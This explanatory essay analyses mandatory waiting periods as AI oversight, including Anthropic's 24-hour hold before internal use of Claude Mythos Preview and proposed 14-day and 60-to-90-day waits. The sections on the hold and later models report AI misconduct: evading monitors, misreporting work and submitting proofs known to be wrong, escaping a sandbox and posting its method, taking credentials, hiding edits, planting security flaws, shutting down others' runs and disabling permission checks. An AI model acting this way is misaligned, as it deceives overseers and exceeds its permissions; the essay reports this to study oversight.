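# Mandatory waiting periods between proposal and approval as an AI oversight mechanism

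## What a waiting period is and how it could improve a decision

A mandatory waiting period is a fixed minimum time that must pass after a proposal before anyone may approve it or carry it out. Governments mostly use waiting periods for choices that people might regret. Several US states make gun buyers wait, and laws in the United States and elsewhere impose waits before abortion, sterilization, marriage, divorce and adoption. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, the economist Grossmann (2025) writes that these laws "decouple choice from action". People keep all their options but can't act on them immediately.

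In artificial intelligence, the proposal is usually to release a new model, use it inside the company that built it, or change a system that people already use. AI developers began to adopt short waiting periods for such proposals in 2026. Whether a waiting period improves a decision depends on what people do with the time and on a few details of the rule that are easy to overlook.

### Reviews, vetoes, pauses and rights to cancel

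In a review, someone tests the model, reads the evidence and argues with the proposer. Reviewers can finish in an afternoon without any waiting period, and a thirty-day waiting period can end before anyone has opened the file. Some waiting periods also give someone a veto, which is the power to refuse the proposal, but in the others only the proposer can decide not to go ahead.

A waiting period ends on a set date, whereas a pause lasts until somebody decides to start again. Both have supporters in the debate over AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, lists speed limits among five principles for legislation but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones (quoted in Häggström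 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The restart would depend on how the talks go rather than on a date.

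A right to cancel, unlike a waiting period, applies after the action. A buyer signs a contract and then has some days to undo it. This works for a sofa, which the buyer can return to the shop, but much less well for an AI model, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. A right to cancel also places no burden on buyers who are sure of their decision, while a waiting period, as Grossmann points out, delays everyone, including those who thought the matter through long ago.

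### From training to release

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further to behave as the developer wants (post-training), saving versions called snapshots along the way. Internal deployment usually comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. The developer may then release the model to customers or the public.

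For example, Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7, and even then offered the model only to partner organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work.

A waiting period that applies only to public release can begin after the developer has already used the model internally for weeks, and it never begins for a model that isn't released. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally by their developers first, and some never to be released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research,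 with little outside oversight.

### The details of the rule

Six features are enough to describe almost any waiting period.

| Feature | What the rule has to settle |
|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Which event begins the count: the end of training, a notice to a regulator, a public announcement |
| Length | Hours, days or months; the same for every proposal or longer for risky ones |
| Visibility | Who can see the proposal during the wait: the proposer's colleagues, a regulator, everybody |
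| Stop power | Who can block or change the proposal during the wait or at its end |
| Default at expiry | Whether the proposal goes ahead or lapses if nobody has acted |
| Waiver | Who can shorten or skip the wait, and on what grounds |

Length gets most of the attention, but it may be the least important of the six features. The default, for example, determines what happens when an overworked reviewer does nothing. Depending on the rule, the proposal is either approved or lapses, and a proposer whose proposal would lapse has a strong reason to seek a signature. If proposers can waive the waiting period themselves, the rule is only advisory.

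A waiting period most easily becomes ineffective when its findings can't stop the proposal. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats waiting as an option in the financial sense, meaning that the firm keeps the right to invest later, when it knows more. It also repeats a caution from earlier work that a staged decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right, a limit to the possible loss, and a meaningful decision still to make at the end. A company that will launch on the fifteenth day regardless of what anyone finds has no such decision left, so the wait only delays its launch.

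### How a delay could help

*Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that rules about the timing of laws can curb agency problems, where people who act on behalf of others serve themselves, and can correct faults in deliberation. The most familiar such fault is passion. In *Explaining social behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster writes that emotions "tend to have a short half-life", so any obstacle to immediate action may be a remedy, and that authorities count on this when they make people wait. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves. Cooling-off, the fading of anger, excitement or sales pressure, requires only time.

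It is less clear how much of this applies to an AI company. Excitement before a launch may well fade in two weeks, but any pressure to rush the release that comes from a competitor's lead or the revenue at stake will still be there when the wait ends.

New information may arrive during a waiting period without any effort by the developer. Another laboratory may report a fault in a similar model, or a rival may release something that changes the comparison. Fagan and Khan, writing on the timing of legal rules, cite a model in which lawmakers do better to delay when the legal environment is becoming more certain and the early benefits of the rule are small. But most of what a developer needs to know concerns its own model, and it has to run tests to learn that. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes the same distinction for firms that buy AI. A firm that merely waits learns nothing specific to its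 own organization, while one that pays for a limited trial does, and can still decide later.

Delay can also give outsiders time to object. The fullest account of how comes from a 1989 political science paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, in which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain why the US Congress keeps imposing slow, unpopular procedures on its agencies. Their explanation starts with what happens when an agency acts first and adopts a rule that departs from the deal Congress and the president struck. The House, the Senate and the president must all agree to undo the rule, and often one of them prefers it to the old deal. Meanwhile, the people who gain from the rule have organized to defend it, so complete reversal is close to impossible.

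A slow, public procedure prevents this. In formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, collect views, often publish a provisional rule and collect views again, and hold a hearing with witnesses before it can issue a final rule. Affected groups alert legislators while the old policy is still in force, so legislators do not have to watch the agency themselves. A widely used AI model creates a similar problem, because customers build products on it and resist its withdrawal. A waiting period helps only if outsiders can see the proposal and someone who listens to them has stop power, which are two of the features in the table, and if outsiders actually read the proposal.

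A waiting period may help before any wait begins by deterring some proposals. If every proposal must wait two weeks, proposers may not submit marginal ones, or ones whose flaws they expect a careful reader to find. The wait also gives proposers time to drop their own ideas. Grossmann opens his paper with Fontenelle's story about the philosopher Leibniz, who thought of marrying at fifty. The person he hoped to marry asked for time to reflect, which gave Leibniz time to reflect too, and he never married. Deterrence requires no work during the wait, except that someone must sometimes read proposals carefully for proposers to fear that their flaws will be found. It is also crude, because a delay discourages proposals of low value to the proposer, and these can easily include dull repairs that make a system safer.

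Lastly, waits might slow AI development as a whole. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slower gains in capability so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". A single wait before release does not necessarily slow development. If engineers train the next model during the last one's two-week wait, every release arrives two weeks late, but the interval between releases stays the same. The pace falls only when developers need the waiting model for the next step, as they would under recursive self-improvement, where AI models build more capable models that then do the same.

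Slowing AI development makes it safer only if safety research uses the extra time to reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of running a model, which accrues each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which accrues with each gain in capability. Without safety research, a slower pace leaves the danger of each gain unchanged and adds months of danger from running models. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months. At that rate, two weeks would lower it by about a tenth. The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

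### When a wait is worth its cost

A rough test puts the main quantities side by side. A wait of T days pays if

h × d × L > (1 − h) × c × T

Here h is the chance that the proposal is harmful, d is the chance that the wait exposes the harm and changes the decision, L is the loss avoided, and c is the value lost by delaying a good proposal for a day. The left side is the expected gain from catching bad proposals, and the right side is the expected loss from delaying good ones.

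In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to change an AI system. There is a 5% chance that the change is harmful, in which case it would cause a $10 million loss. Each day of delay to a good change costs $5,000, and the wait lasts 14 days, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.95 × $5,000 × 14, or $66,500. If the wait has a 20% chance of preventing the loss from a harmful change (d = 20%), its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $100,000, which exceeds the cost. If d is 5%, the expected benefit is $25,000, which is less than the cost. The two are equal when d is about 13.3%.

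The winning and losing cases involve the same proposal and differ only in what people do during the fortnight. The value of d is the chance that somebody finds the fault multiplied by the chance that the finding changes the decision. Reviewers who find 40% of harmful changes and prevail half the time yield a d of 20%. Without the power to stop a change, the same diligent reviewers may yield a d of almost zero. Rubber-stamping means approving after the wait without having used the time to examine the proposal. It also puts d near zero, because reviewers are unlikely to find the fault, and the company still pays the $66,500.

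A longer wait does not rescue a weak one, because d flattens as T grows. Reviewers find the easy faults first, and no amount of time exposes some of the others. A common formula for jobs of uncertain length has this shape. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish an AI model's weights, uses it for the chance that selected defenders get the model working before everyone else receives it: 1 − e^(−μτ), where τ is the length of the window and μ the rate at which such jobs finish. Suppose that d follows the same curve, that reviewers could ever catch and stop only a quarter of harmful changes, and that each fortnight brings out four-fifths of what remains in that quarter. With the other numbers as before:

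| Wait | d | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13.8% | $69,100 | $33,250 | +$35,850 |
| 14 days | 20.0% | $100,000 | $66,500 | +$33,500 |
| 28 days | 24.0% | $120,000 | $133,000 | −$13,000 |
| 42 days | 24.8% | $124,000 | $199,500 | −$75,500 |

The best length works out to about ten days, and a wait of more than about 25 days loses money. An extra day is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.95 percentage points to d.

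The test counts cooling-off in the proposer only if it shows up in d, and it omits the benefits of deterring proposals and slowing the overall pace. It also assumes that each day of delay is equally harmful, which is false when a rival is about to launch. It leaves out the harm that can build up during the wait, most clearly when a security repair is waiting for approval. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes a term for this harm.

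The loss L is the most problematic input for AI. If it rises from $10 million to $1 billion, the wait breaks even at a d of 0.13%. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can therefore justify nearly any delay, and estimates of the possible loss differ enormously. Evidence about d is easier to find, because other fields have used waiting periods for decades and researchers have sometimes counted how many decisions changed.

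## Anthropic's 24-hour hold before using a new model internally

In February 2026, Anthropic made its staff wait for a new model for the first time. Training had suggested that the model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, would be far more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic kept it out of the company's agentic tools, in which a model works through long tasks on its own, for 24 hours while a team reviewed its alignment. Alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

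With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Snapshots went straight into tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands with few requests for permission. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model with this access could damage the company's systems or work against the company from within.

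### Inside the 24 hours

Only a small testing group could use the model during the hold. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. One was an automated audit, in which another AI model put the new one through simulated situations. The team also ran a version of the audit while suppressing the new model's internal signs of recognizing a test.

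Other assessments tested how well the model could evade safeguards, how much it could reason without writing anything down, and whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The team also reviewed its recent behavior in training and gave it a week's worth of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents. Security specialists checked whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

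The team then combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before the company lifted the block. The default was strict, because the model would have stayed out of the agentic tools if nobody had acted, but the standard for passing was much looser. Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks, and its account gives no score that the model had to reach on any test. Without a pass mark, the leaders had to decide at short notice how much each bad result mattered.

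The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It could also do more reasoning that left no written trace, which makes scheming harder to spot. It misrepresented its own work, reporting steps it had not carried out and submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. But it refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The team recommended going ahead, and staff were given access to the model.

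### What staff found afterwards

In the weeks that followed, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computer) and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights.

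Several of the other incidents resemble things the review had looked at.

| Behavior | During the 24-hour review | In later use of early versions |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Refused to help steal weights or root keys | Took passwords and other credentials from the memory of running programs |
| Concealment | Completed hidden side tasks more often without alerting a monitor | Edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the version history |
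| Dishonesty about work | Invented steps and submitted proofs it knew to be wrong | Planted security flaws in software it was checking, then reported them as existing flaws |
| Damage | No comparable finding | Shut down every user's similar test runs when a researcher asked it to stop one |

The results on theft best show what went wrong. In the review, specialists tested whether the model would commit an obvious crime against the company, and it refused. In later use, nobody asked it to steal anything, but it took credentials to get past an obstacle in an ordinary task. Anthropic believes that in nearly all of the incidents, the model used unacceptable means to finish a task it had been given. A review that looks for hostile goals can correctly pass such a model and still give little indication of the harm it will do.

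Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it let staff use them, and that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviors. It believes the risk turned out to be manageable and the final version was greatly improved. It also judged the hold worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

In this case, the team recommended deployment, so the hold delayed staff access to the model by a day but did not change the decision. The review's findings may have made staff more watchful, but Anthropic does not describe any restriction that resulted from them.

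### How much a day can reveal

Anthropic partly blames the failure on the short window, which it says pushed the team towards the most blatant problems. The full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, most of which came later, took many hundreds of hours of expert time, while twenty people working twelve hours each would put in only 240. Some of the tests also needed troubleshooting, and the company now wants to try them on an even earlier snapshot so that repairs don't use up part of the window.

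Rare behavior is a harder problem. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (a completion is a single output from the model). It found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than one in 500,000. If a behavior occurs independently with probability p in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

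A test needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of catching a behavior at least once, where p is the probability that the behavior occurs in a given sample. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 samples requires 30,000, and one that occurs once in 500,000 requires 1.5 million. A test with 100,000 samples would almost certainly catch the first behavior but would have only an 18% chance of catching the second.

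These figures are rough. Testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, which should make it more frequent than in normal use. But the incidents that worried Anthropic most came up in long sessions on networked computers, and its automated audit did not reproduce those sessions well. Thousands of short tests can run overnight, but it is much harder to simulate thousands of realistic working days, and a person or a program then has to review the results.

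A longer hold would not necessarily have solved this. Anthropic found the incidents after many employees had given the model many kinds of work under monitoring, and the hold prevented such wide use. A month with the same small group might have produced better tests, but it would not have covered the same variety of tasks. Anthropic's remedy is to run more of its tests inside the real agentic tools. It could also open access in stages, starting with staff whose work gives the model little chance to do damage.

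More time to think might have helped in one respect, because some of the evidence was already in the training records. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut a task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. It used the same technique in the sandbox escape. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behavior before it deployed the model internally, but could not tell whether the model would do such things in real use.

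More hours also help little if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested. In November, cheema (2026) highlighted a newer measure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seems to shape what the model does. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released that month, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

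A hold also doesn't protect staff or outsiders from accidents during the tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as such evaluations require.

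Even so, a one-day hold costs little. In the earlier invented example, 5% of changes are harmful and cost $10 million each, and each day of delay to a good change costs $5,000. A one-day wait then has an expected cost of $4,750 and pays for itself if it stops about 1% of the harmful changes. A frontier developer would lose far more than $5,000 from a day without its best model, but it could also lose more than $10 million if the model stole weights. A day of testing could plausibly catch a model that steals weights on request, and that alone may justify the hold. A day is too short for most of the other benefits a waiting period might bring. Excitement about a new model will hardly have faded by the next day, and outsiders cannot object to something they have not heard about.

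### Rules that start at release

The strongest argument for the hold is that it applies before a model is used internally, while most rules and promises about frontier models take effect when a developer releases one. For example, the US government's voluntary 30-day review window is counted back from release. Even Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in April, required a published analysis of a significantly more capable model only if the company released it.

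Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.2 before its release, as they had with Mythos Preview. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23, 47 days before the public release. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that during prerelease testing the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

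In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, and had not been through the full set of predeployment tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company intended the model for internal use only, so a waiting period tied to release would never have begun.

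A misaligned model could do harm inside the company that built it before any customer has access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the Mythos Preview system card, describes a model used internally for research, training, security and work on the safeguards for other models. In that position, a misaligned model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide backdoors in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use.

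Internal models get some outside scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not make them wait before using a model. The August report covered Model 2 even though Anthropic had not released it, and three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. The review came out on October 20, after staff had been using Model 2 for at least two months. Reviews like this come too late to affect the decision to start using a model, though they can improve later decisions.

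### Later models and the pressure on testing time

Anthropic appears to have kept some form of review before internal use, since its August report has a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process". The system cards for Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September) have no separate section on this process, so it is unclear whether the review still lasts 24 hours. METR's date for Mythos 5.2 shows that a testable version existed long before release, but not whether staff had to wait to use it.

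Internal use still exposes similar behavior, whatever form the review now takes. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers (programs that screen what a model does) and, very rarely, launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. They are a good reason to keep monitoring a model after it passes review, however long the review took.

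Commercial pressure tends to shorten testing, and people had complained about this before Anthropic introduced the hold. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

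Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. Automation helped its team fit a dozen assessments into a day, which would have been hard to do by hand. But the automated audit was weakest in the long working sessions where the worst behavior later appeared, so the time it saved did not replace observing the model at work. Time pressure also affects written assessments. Anthropic asked Claude to review the August risk assessment and called its criticisms fair. According to The Next Web, the company said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the assessment anyway.

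Anthropic now gives outside testers longer than a day. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release, to study how well it could do AI research and development. METR still ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and it described the result as a preliminary assessment. Anthropic has since promised to wait two weeks, the same length of time, before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

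## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the proposed 60 to 90 days

Anthropic announced its two-week wait on November 30, 2026, in an essay where Amodei also proposed a much longer wait for the whole industry. He wants a law that bars developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model for capabilities research until a waiting period has passed. In a passage Lifland quotes, he suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.

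Both waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data and do other mundane jobs, as they have for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He believes AI may soon be capable of the second kind and that any company would be reckless to try it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

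### What the rule forbids

Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", in the wording Häggström quotes. It only rules out using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, whereas the 24-hour hold kept a new model out of the company's agentic tools altogether. During the 14 days, staff may still use the model for safety research, security work or ordinary software, so the wait would not prevent accidents like those that followed the release of Mythos Preview to staff.

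The proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If each new model were compared with the one before it, a developer could advance in many small steps and never have to wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, instead compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps add up until one of them triggers the rule.

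The start of the clock is just as easy to manipulate, because developers could argue about which snapshot counts as the finished model. annawang's clock starts when the developer files a hash of the model with an outside auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, and any change to the weights produces a different one. The developer can keep training while it waits, but it can only use a version whose hash the auditor has held for the full period.

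A mandatory wait also adds only the days beyond those a developer would have waited anyway. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited staff use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. If a restriction like that lasts two weeks and covers capabilities research, the 14-day rule has no further effect.

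### Why the delay is usually shorter than the wait

In a simple estimate, Häggström calculates that a 14-day wait would delay the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control by less than three months. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach that point. If each generation arrives 14 days late, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days.

He calls this optimistic, and it is an upper limit for six generations. It assumes that no progress happens during the 14 days and that no overhang builds up, meaning a stock of ideas and resources that the company can exploit quickly once the wait ends. In practice, researchers carry on with the previous model. If they work k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then in a wait of T days they complete what would have taken them T/k days with the new one. The time lost is

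T × (1 − 1/k)

The formula holds as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. If it makes research 10% faster, the same wait causes a delay of a little over one day. The delay reaches the full 14 days only if the old model and the human researchers accomplish nothing during the wait.

The value of k today is probably well below two. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If all the AI help so far has about doubled the pace, the speedup from one model to the next must usually be smaller. But k could rise under recursive self-improvement, and each generation would take less time than the one before.

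An example with invented numbers shows what happens then. A company that has been using Model 0 finishes Model 1 on day 0. Each model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did, and each later model would take 160 days to develop with Model 0. The table gives the day the company finishes each model.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 80 | 87 | 110 |
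| Model 3 | 120 | 134 | 180 |
| Model 4 | 140 | 161 | 220 |
| Model 5 | 150 | 178 | 250 |
| Model 6 | 155 | 188 | 270 |

Five 14-day waits total 70 days but delay Model 6 by 33, while five 60-day waits total 300 days but delay it by 115. The delay is a smaller share of the total with the longer wait because the company eventually builds each generation in less time than the wait lasts. With 60-day waits, for example, it finishes Model 4 on day 220, 20 days before it may use Model 3. The company keeps working throughout, but with models that fall further and further behind its best one.

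The waits also have their largest proportional effect late in the process. The company takes five days to get from Model 5 to Model 6 without a wait, and 20 days with a 60-day wait. This partly supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, since the wait weakens the acceleration when it is strongest. But the generations still get shorter, so a fixed wait slows the acceleration without ending it.

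### What the simulations found

Two groups of forecasters have estimated the delays with a far more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period of rapid progress between such milestones.

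| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
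| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of results agree closely, allowing for their different milestones. Superintelligence is the most distant of the three, so the waits have more time to add up before it arrives. Gould and Bostock also attribute the modest totals to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation, however, because both used the AI Futures Project's model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

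Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls his main assumption generous. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's law would cover only significantly more capable models, so developers could use smaller improvements immediately and the delay would shrink. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the company keeps it throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

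The value of these delays depends on what they are meant to achieve. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would provide about four months. The wait is one of five principles in his outline for legislation, and another is a broader power to slow the frontier, which partly answers their objection. But 60 days is not enough by his own estimate of the time required.

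The AI Futures Project wants a longer wait for similar reasons, though Lifland views the 14 days more favorably than Häggström, who says the offer nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland considers the effect "non-negligible" and sees some value in practicing the technique. A company that tries a short wait will learn which teams need the new model, how staff get around the rule and what it loses by waiting. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

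The benefit of a waiting period also depends on whether the developer uses the time for safety research. In Li Gan's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research would reduce the hazard by about 25% in 37 days and about 63% in 126 days. But a waiting period doesn't itself shift computing power to safety research, and the developer may use all of it to build the next model, with the previous model's help. The reduction would then be much smaller.

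Anthropic also recently postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's simulation suggests that this postponement alone, which did not stop other research, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is unclear how many of these Anthropic would have fixed anyway. If the repairs were important, though, the delay improved safety far more than its small effect on the pace of AI would suggest.

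### A wait of nine months

Before Amodei's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group's best guess is that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the invented example above, a 270-day wait would delay the completion of Model 6 from day 155 to about day 483, assuming Model 0 is already old enough to use. The company would build Model 6 with the help of Model 2, whose research speed is an eighth of Model 5's.

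A gap of 60 to 90 days has a safety benefit apart from the delay. The AI Futures Project worries that a capable, misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. If only older models may help with the work, the company faces that danger later and has months to study each model before relying on it. A 14-day gap offers much less of this protection, since the model would still be nearly new when it started work.

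The group also expects that companies would release models to the public before using them for AI research, the reverse of the usual order. A company that cannot use its best model for research for nine months has a strong reason to earn money from it in the meantime. Outsiders would then see what the model can do before it speeds up the next round of research.

The long wait should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. If new models add little to the speed of research, as these people expect, the rule will barely slow it. The rule has its largest effect if they are wrong and progress becomes fast and dangerous. This follows from the formula above, in which the wait slows research more as k rises.

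A wait this long would still be a crude way to limit risk. The AI Futures Project admits that the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for danger. Ideally, it would have independent assessors estimate the risk at each company and require the company to stay below a limit. A developer could then move sooner if it switched to safer but less efficient methods, whereas a fixed wait would be just as long after the switch.

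### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

A ban on one kind of work requires somebody to recognize that work, and Amodei's spectrum shows how hard this is. Suppose a new model finds a bug in the software that trains all of Anthropic's models. Fixing it makes the next training run more reliable, which is good for safety, and also faster, which makes the next model more capable. Under Anthropic's wording, whether the ban covers this work depends on whether the research is "aimed at" improving capabilities, and an outsider cannot see the researchers' purpose by reading the code.

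The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would find the two very difficult to separate because companies know far more than the regulator does. The group is more hopeful that auditors with access to a model's activity could tell whether it was helping with AI research of any kind, which the group calls "doable with some iteration". It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

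A rule that kept a new model out of safety research would slow the work that the wait is supposed to allow, because the new model may be the best tool for finding faults in itself and its predecessors. The AI Futures Project proposes that a company set aside some of its computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with a few exceptions for secrets such as the model's design. The company could still use that computing power for capabilities research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is easier than judging what it was for. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, making the safety research less relevant to the models they use.

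Anthropic already has outsiders who could check its 14-day promise. CyberScoop reports that it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators could compare the date a model finished training with the logs of what staff asked it to do. Clear violations, such as setting a new model to work on its successor's training code on day three, should be easy to find, but less clear cases, such as the bug in the training software, would still be a matter of opinion.

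### Rivals that do not wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum in Amodei's range. A Reuters report in The Straits Times links the gap to the race between laboratories and to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that the delay did not alarm investors, although one morning's share price is weak evidence.

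The modelling helps explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait. Amodei describes the American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the simulations are roughly right, a 14-day wait delays a company's progress to superintelligence by about a month, and a leading company might still stay ahead. A 60-day wait delays it by about four months, which could be its whole lead. Amodei therefore wants a law requiring every American developer to observe the longer wait.

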